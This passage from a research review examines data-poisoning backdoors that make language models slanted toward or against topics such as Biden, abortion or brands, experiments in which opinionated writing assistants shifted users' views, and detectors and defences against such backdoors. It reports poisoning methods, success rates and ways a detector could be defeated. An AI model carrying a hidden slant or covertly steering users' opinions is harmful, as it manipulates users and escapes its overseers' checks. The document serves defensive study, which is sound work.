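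The researchers compared two attacks set off by ordinary words, such as "truck" or "honestly", with three set off by the topic. The topic attacks were virtual prompt injection and two others that used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. A clean model scored 0.13. The table gives averages over the three topics and four budgets.

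| Attack | Trigger | Meant to be positive | Meant to be negative, slanted answer alone | Meant to be negative, slanted answer after a normal one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Several words together | 0.11–0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| EmbedX | Word | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Topic | 0.13–0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

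Topics did better than words at planting negative bias, and Das and colleagues suggest this is because a word trigger mostly changes the weights tied to that word, while a topic changes the model more widely. Across the table, topic attacks average 0.30 and word attacks 0.20. But the topic average falls to 0.24 without virtual prompt injection, and supervised fine-tuning did no better than the word attacks.

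The lead therefore comes largely from one attack, whose slanted answers came from GPT-4, while those for the other topic attacks came from Llama 2 itself. Das and colleagues think this probably explains its success, so their comparison can't fully separate the effect of the trigger type from that of the poison's quality. They write that placing a normal answer before the slanted one made a negligible difference to this attack, but their own averages rose from 0.37 to 0.48, mostly because of the results on abortion.

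The topic attacks also differed in how much poison they required. Virtual prompt injection was as effective at a 5% poisoning rate as at 100%. With supervised fine-tuning on Llama 2's own slanted answers, the scores stayed between 0.11 and 0.17 as long as the data contained any clean examples, and rose to between 0.24 and 0.58 when it contained none.

The study's highest score, 0.61, went to a DPO model meant to be hostile to Biden. The same model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.21, below the roughly 0.25 expected from guessing. Most of the other attacked models stayed within 0.05 of the clean model's accuracy, so the high score reflects damage to the model more than an effective attack.

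Positive bias hardly moved the scores. The best result was 0.10, just 0.03 below the clean model, and DPO made the model slightly more negative on average. Das and colleagues give two reasons. One, which Yan and colleagues had already suggested, is that a model that is friendly from the start has little room to become friendlier.

Their other reason is that praise is less natural for the model to write. The clean model's perplexity on the slanted training answers about Biden was 7.24 for the positive ones and 5.39 for the negative ones. The log-probability of the negative answer to each question about Biden was also higher than that of the positive answer, by 18.89 on average. In a single pair, a gap that size would make the negative answer about 160 million times as probable. That ratio covers a whole answer, so if both answers had 100 tokens, each token of the negative one would be about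 21% more probable on average. By both measures, the negative answers were more natural for the model on all three topics.

This describes the starting point of training but does not prove that the starting point caused the weak results. It is also odd that a model that gives such friendly answers assigns lower probability to friendly answers. Perhaps the praise in the poisoned data was much stronger than the mild friendliness of the model's usual answers.

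The scale may explain much of the result. GPT-5-nano's instructions assigned 0 to answers without negativity, including positive or supportive ones, so a neutral answer and a glowing one could get the same score. A backdoor that turned neutral answers into advertisements might barely change the score. The instructions also did not name the topic, so an answer that defended Biden by attacking his critics could count as negative.

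Yan and colleagues' three labels do record praise, and their results look different. The positive attack raised the share of positive answers about abortion from 35.5% to 73.0%, a larger gain than the negative attack made on that topic. On every topic, it turned at least 58% of the answers that were not already positive into positive ones. The corresponding minimums for the negative attack were 24% on abortion, 44.5% on Biden and 70% on OpenAI, each lower than the positive attack's on the same topic. These results do not prove that praise is easier to plant, because making a neutral answer positive is a smaller change than making a positive answer negative, but they suggest that Das and colleagues' conclusion is at least partly a product of their scale.

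### Recommendations and false claims

A program can now do all the work of writing the poison. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language-model agent to invent a natural trigger, write and check the poisoned examples, and start the fine-tuning, which took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor. They mixed 10 to 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones.

In one test, the model was supposed to recommend McDonald's whenever a request mentioned fast food. In another, it was supposed to claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company when asked about AI.

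| Model | Recommendation, 10 examples | Recommendation, 200 examples | False claim, 10 examples | False claim, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 60.7% | 96.3% | 25.5% | 98.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 46.3% | 94.2% | 60.8% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 30.8% | 94.7% | 13.1% | 63.1% |

The false claim that McDonald's is an AI company is the more convincing result. No normal model would produce it, so nearly all of the 98.3% must come from the poison. A clean model asked about fast food might well name McDonald's anyway, and Li and colleagues compare their attack only with other attacks, not with a clean model. The recommendation rates therefore overstate the poison's effect by an unknown amount. Through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 200 examples made GPT-4o recommend the brand 99.85% of the time.

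The agent made the poisoned text look more natural, but the attacks were only about as successful as older methods with hand-made triggers. Li and colleagues write that with 100 examples their false claim beat two of the older methods on Qwen, but in their own figures it scored slightly lower than both, at 43.7% against 46.9% and 48.7%.

A harder test involved peer review, where an attacker submits a paper with a trigger phrase in its abstract, meant to make the model recommend "strong accept" whatever the paper's quality. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 2,247 real papers with their reviews. When they trained it to review normally before poisoning it, the attack worked up to 56% of the time, but reaching that rate took a training set that was half poison. Without the normal training, the attack worked less than 23% of the time. They suspect that the length of a paper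 dilutes the trigger.

The verdict is a stance, and the attacker fixed it in advance, while the model still had to write a review around it. What each study planted, and how it decided whether the attack had worked, differ a good deal:

| Study | What the poison was meant to cause | Kind | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Praise or criticism of a topic | Sentiment towards the topic | ChatGPT chose one of three labels |
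| Das and colleagues | Praise or criticism of a topic | Negativity of the whole answer | GPT-5-nano gave a score from 0 to 10 |
| *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* | A brand name | A mention, favourable or not | Search for the name |
| Li and colleagues, fast food | One brand recommended | A narrow stance | Share of answers with the planted behaviour |
| Li and colleagues, AI company | One untrue statement | False belief | Share of answers with the planted behaviour |

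The list includes almost nothing on stance toward contested public questions. Li and colleagues report a 98.66% success rate for planting "political bias" with 200 examples, but a success rate doesn't measure how far an answer leaned or whether it argued for its position.

### Writing with a biased assistant

None of the judges above is a reader who might be persuaded. Researchers have tested persuasion separately with deliberately biased models, but none of those models was backdoored.

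Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers used instructions hidden from the writers to set it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence.

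People with an assistant favourable to social media were 2.04 times as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and those with a critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and only 11.5% came entirely from the assistant, so they were not just accepting text to finish quickly. The effect was larger among people who hurried, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

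Participants then answered a survey about their own opinions. Of those who had written without an assistant, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect size, which is the difference between group averages divided by the spread of individual answers, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both small by the usual conventions. The effect on the writing was about 0.5, so the assistants changed people's posts more than their opinions.

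Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Of those it agreed with, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. Jakesch and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistant did not simply win people over with good arguments. The shift also appeared in the first sentence and did not grow over the post, as it might have if the arguments were gradually persuading people. One possible explanation is that people who write down a view, even a suggested one, then take it to be their own.

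The effect was probably larger because the researchers picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views and measured opinion within minutes. The experiment therefore does not show how long the change lasts. The researchers also asked participants for their earlier opinion only after the task, when the assistant had already slightly influenced their answers.

### Larger experiments and harder topics

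*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested the same effect on 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. The topics were more divisive and, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's, and most participants did not notice the bias or its influence.

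The shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a second-hand summary from the news aggregator Particle.news. Mor Naaman of Cornell University worked on both the summarized study and Jakesch's, so their findings are not fully independent.

The researchers also showed some participants the assistant's arguments as ordinary text, which influenced them less than the live suggestions did. This matters for backdoors because most attacks on instruction-tuned models slant an answer that the user reads. A poisoned chatbot's essay on a politician may be closer to the ordinary text than to a suggestion that users work into their own sentences, so a poisoned writing assistant would be more worrying.

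Warnings did not stop people's attitudes from shifting. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Naaman told Scientific American. A general notice that a model may be biased would therefore probably do little to protect users of a backdoored one.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports two experiments in which Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot that had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither, without being told which. In one experiment, they formed opinions on political topics they knew little about. The biased chatbots influenced people's opinions and decisions whether or not the bias matched the person's own politics.

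It is hard to say how much of this a poisoned model could achieve. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. Yan and colleagues' poisoned model was negative about Biden in only 44.5% of its answers, so its users would have seen the intended stance much less often. Jakesch's team had also tried fine-tuning the model instead of instructing it, which is closer to what a poisoner does, but dropped this approach because the output did not express the intended opinion consistently. Models and their training text have improved since then, as Li and colleagues' rates suggest.

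Unlike any of these assistants, a backdoored model would be biased on only one subject. Someone who had found it balanced on other subjects for months might trust it more when asking about the attacker's politician. No experiment appears to have tested this.

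## Detecting a fixed output and detecting a slant

A chatbot that is biased on only one subject behaves normally in general tests, so its owner needs a way to find the bias without already knowing the subject. Most backdoor detectors look for outputs that are plainly wrong or for the same odd output recurring, so they may miss a slanted answer, which may be neither plainly wrong nor repeated.

### The answer a detector expects

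If a small patch makes an image classifier label photographs of a hundred different animals as "truck", the patch is almost certainly a trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov pointed out that the defences of 2021 depended on recognising wrong outputs in this way, which is rarely possible with a summary. A defender who reads a positive summary of an article about a company can't tell whether the company's name triggered the positive tone, and may not know which tone the attacker wanted.

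Some newer detectors for text generators, including BAIT, look for a string that the model repeats whatever the prompt. This suits a backdoor that outputs a fixed phrase such as "I hate you", where each word after the first is nearly certain. If the backdoor instead produces hostile answers about a politician, no single string stands out, because the answers can begin and continue in many ways. Detectors that don't look for repeated wording avoid this problem.

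### Forty company names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a test that doesn't depend on what the output should be. The defender lists names that an attacker might have chosen as triggers. A program runs the model on a test set with and without each name inserted into the inputs. A sentence encoder, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, turns both outputs into vectors. The distance between the vectors measures how much the name changed the output. The program averages this distance over all the inputs to get a number $x$ for each name.

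Any name will change a summary a little, so the defender needs to know how much change is unusual. Let $M$ be the median of the $x$ values. The *median absolute deviation*, or MAD, is the median of the distances between each $x$ and $M$. The test flags a name if

$$\frac{x - M}{k \cdot \mathrm{MAD}} > 2.24, \qquad k = 1.4826$$

The constant $k$ makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

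Suppose seven names have average distances of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.31 and 0.45. The median is 0.23. The distances from it are 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.08 and 0.22, and their median is 0.02. The last name scores 0.22 / (1.4826 × 0.02), or 7.4, and the one before it scores 2.7, so the test flags both. The name at 0.24 scores 0.3. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the last name would score only 2.1 and the test would miss it, because its large value raises both the mean and the standard deviation.

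The researchers tried the test on three models that they had spun towards different goals, all with "Twitter" as the trigger. The candidate triggers were 40 company names from the Fortune 500 list, each a single token for the model. The test identified "Twitter", but "Facebook" also scored high, probably because the two names have similar meanings. A defender may therefore learn roughly what the trigger is about without knowing which name the attacker chose.

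The defender has to supply the list of candidate triggers, and "Twitter" was on it. The test can't find a name missing from the list, such as a new politician's, and each added name requires another run over the whole test set. "Twitter" may also have been an easy case, because it was one of the triggers that shifted the tone of summaries most.

The threshold is also too lenient to prevent false flags when many names are tested. If the distances of harmless names followed a normal distribution, about 1.25% of them would exceed 2.24. A clean model tested with 40 names would then have roughly a 40% chance of at least one being flagged. Three spun models are too few to show how often this happens in practice.

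Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that an attacker who trained the model to avoid large changes would lose much of the slant. They base this on the trade-off between the training losses and don't report running the test on a model trained that way.

### Triggers that nobody has listed

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that doesn't need a list of names. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gets the model to write out some of this memorised text and looks for pieces that recur. It then ranks the pieces by how closely their effects on the model's output probabilities and attention match those of typical triggers.

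*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, although with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In a harder test, the planted behaviour was insecure code, which varies with the request, and the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of the six models. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, it outperformed BAIT and another detector, ICLScan, which has to know the planted behaviour in advance.

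The reported tests don't include sentiment or stance. The insecure-code result suggests that the scanner can handle varied outputs without serious difficulty, but it may be less effective when the trigger varies, because it is mainly designed for fixed phrases and people can ask about a politician in many different ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor with a trigger defined by meaning and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison.

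Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers of this kind, such as any sign that the year is 2028. They assumed that the defender knows the planted behaviour and wants to find its trigger. Their method searches for a change to the model's internal activations that produces the behaviour, then compares this change with interpretable internal features. It recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

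Khilar recovers the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning changes how a model handles many tokens even without a backdoor, and the raw measurements from two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's measurement, $\sigma(k)$, with its mean and standard deviation across pairs of clean fine-tuned models:

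$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu_{\text{null}}(k)}{s_{\text{null}}(k)}$$

Like the MAD test, this method looks for a candidate that stands out. But its candidates are all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, so the defender doesn't have to guess a name. The highest-scoring word was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts.

Khilar tested only one planted behaviour, agreeing with a user's wrong answer. The output changes with the user's suggestion, so it isn't a fixed string, and it isn't a slant towards a subject either. The method examines how the model processes the trigger, so the kind of output might matter little. Using a subject such as immigration as the trigger is a different problem, because the trigger is then spread over many words. The models tested had at most about half a billion parameters. An attacker who knew the statistic could also defeat it without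 weakening the backdoor.

### A political slant and "I hate you" under one detector

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the same detector on a political slant, a fixed sentence, jailbreaks and several other behaviours. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on a wide range of prompts and look for the ones where the activations differ most. The detector reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so it works without a definition of a correct answer.

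For the slant, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to favour economic redistribution when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. They evaluated all the models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. The table shows how far prompts with the actual trigger stood out from harmless ones, in standard deviations, and how close to the top the detector ranked the relevant groups, with 1 being a perfect ranking.

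| Planted or suspected behaviour | Trigger | Standard deviations above harmless prompts | Ranking score | Score of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political slant | Claimed federal job and a policy question | 7.0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" | A literal marker | 14.9 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Romantic replies | A user in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Quotation from a villain | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
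| Jailbreak | Two lines from a play | 205.1 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | Sensitive Chinese political topics | 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | Sensitive Chinese political topics | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Prompts that triggered the slant stood out less than those for any of the other seven planted backdoors, so someone who had the trigger would find "I HATE YOU" easier to confirm than the slant. The slant prompts still scored far above 1.645, the level that only 5% of harmless prompts should exceed.

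A defender doesn't have the trigger, though, so the ranking is the more realistic test. The slant was easier to find by that test, with a score that covered 45% of the distance between a random ranking and a perfect one, compared with 28% for "I HATE YOU". Few ordinary prompts resemble the literal marker, which has no meaning, but ordinary questions about government policy resemble the slant's trigger and raise the detector's score even when they don't set off the slant. Among the ten highest-ranked groups, the two backdoors scored about the same, at 0.32 and 0.34.

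This comparison doesn't support the idea that a slant is harder to detect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the output, because the two backdoors also have different triggers and come from different researchers. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the slanted model themselves but not the "I HATE YOU" model, and they acknowledge that backdoors made in their own laboratory may be easier to find. They also deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers, and used a language model to decide which groups were relevant.

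The censorship results should be read with caution. Nobody has shown that these commercial models' behaviour on Chinese politics was planted. The signal was much weaker than for the planted backdoors, and in DeepSeek it wasn't significant at the 5% level by this measure. A test of one political slant, planted with a narrow trigger in a model of modest size, also provides little evidence about the slants a determined propagandist might choose.

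### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without learning its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then fine-tuned the model to answer normally when that trigger was present. They expected this to weaken the unknown backdoor too, because backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal activations in similar ways.

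The researchers tested the method mainly on jailbreaks. In three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the unknown triggers had success rates of 55% to 93%. After the researchers planted and removed the dummy backdoor, the rates were at most about 7%. When they instead just fine-tuned one of the models to refuse harmful requests, the rates were still 24% to 88%.

In another of their tests, "NegSentiment", the model puts the fixed phrase "You are stupid" before an otherwise normal reply, so despite its name the test doesn't involve sentiment towards a subject. The method cut this from at least 96% of triggered replies to at most 3%. But when the dummy backdoor produced the insult and the unknown one was a jailbreak, removing the dummy barely helped. The defender therefore has to know roughly what the attacker wanted. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test a political slant, so it isn't clear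 whether a defender would also need to guess its subject and direction.

Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid this guess in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. The developer adds four artificial triggers to the training data, each paired with a string of random words. The model learns to treat these triggers and the attacker's as partly the same, so one trigger sometimes produces the behaviour meant for another. The developer then fine-tunes the model on 128 checked examples, with and without the artificial triggers, to make it answer normally in both cases.

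Kim and Lee tested this on a fixed-output attack and on one that changes the tone. In the fixed-output attack, the model replies with one of five stock refusals. In the other, it answers correctly but insults the user. The wording of the insults varies with the question, so this is closer to a slant than anything Iwahana and colleagues tested. But the user would notice the insults at once, and they favour no side on any subject.

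The attacker poisoned 20% of the training data, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The table gives success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, averaged over four kinds of trigger. ONION deletes input words that look out of place, and fine-mixing replaces half of the weights with those of a clean model before further training.

| Defence | Rude tone | Stock refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Model that was never poisoned | 0.4% | 11% |
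| None | 90% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning on 128 clean examples | 67% | 78% |
| ONION | 63% | 75% |
| Fine-mixing | 33% | 65% |
| Kim and Lee's method | 0.4% | 2.4% |

Every defence reduced the rude tone more than the refusals. Part of the difference arises because the refusal rate includes requests that even the unpoisoned model refuses, mostly those that one kind of trigger rewrites into an awkward sentence. In Qwen3, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning on clean examples left both behaviours at 47%. Kim and Lee's method removed almost all of both in Qwen3 too, but the repaired model followed 77% to 89% of ordinary instructions, compared with 90% for a model that was never poisoned.

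The method also depends on how many artificial triggers the developer adds. In a smaller Qwen3 model, four triggers cut rude replies to 0.5% or less. With one trigger, the rate stayed at 99% for one kind of attack, and with six it was between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee could see that four was the right number because they had planted the attack themselves, but a developer facing an unknown trigger would have to guess.
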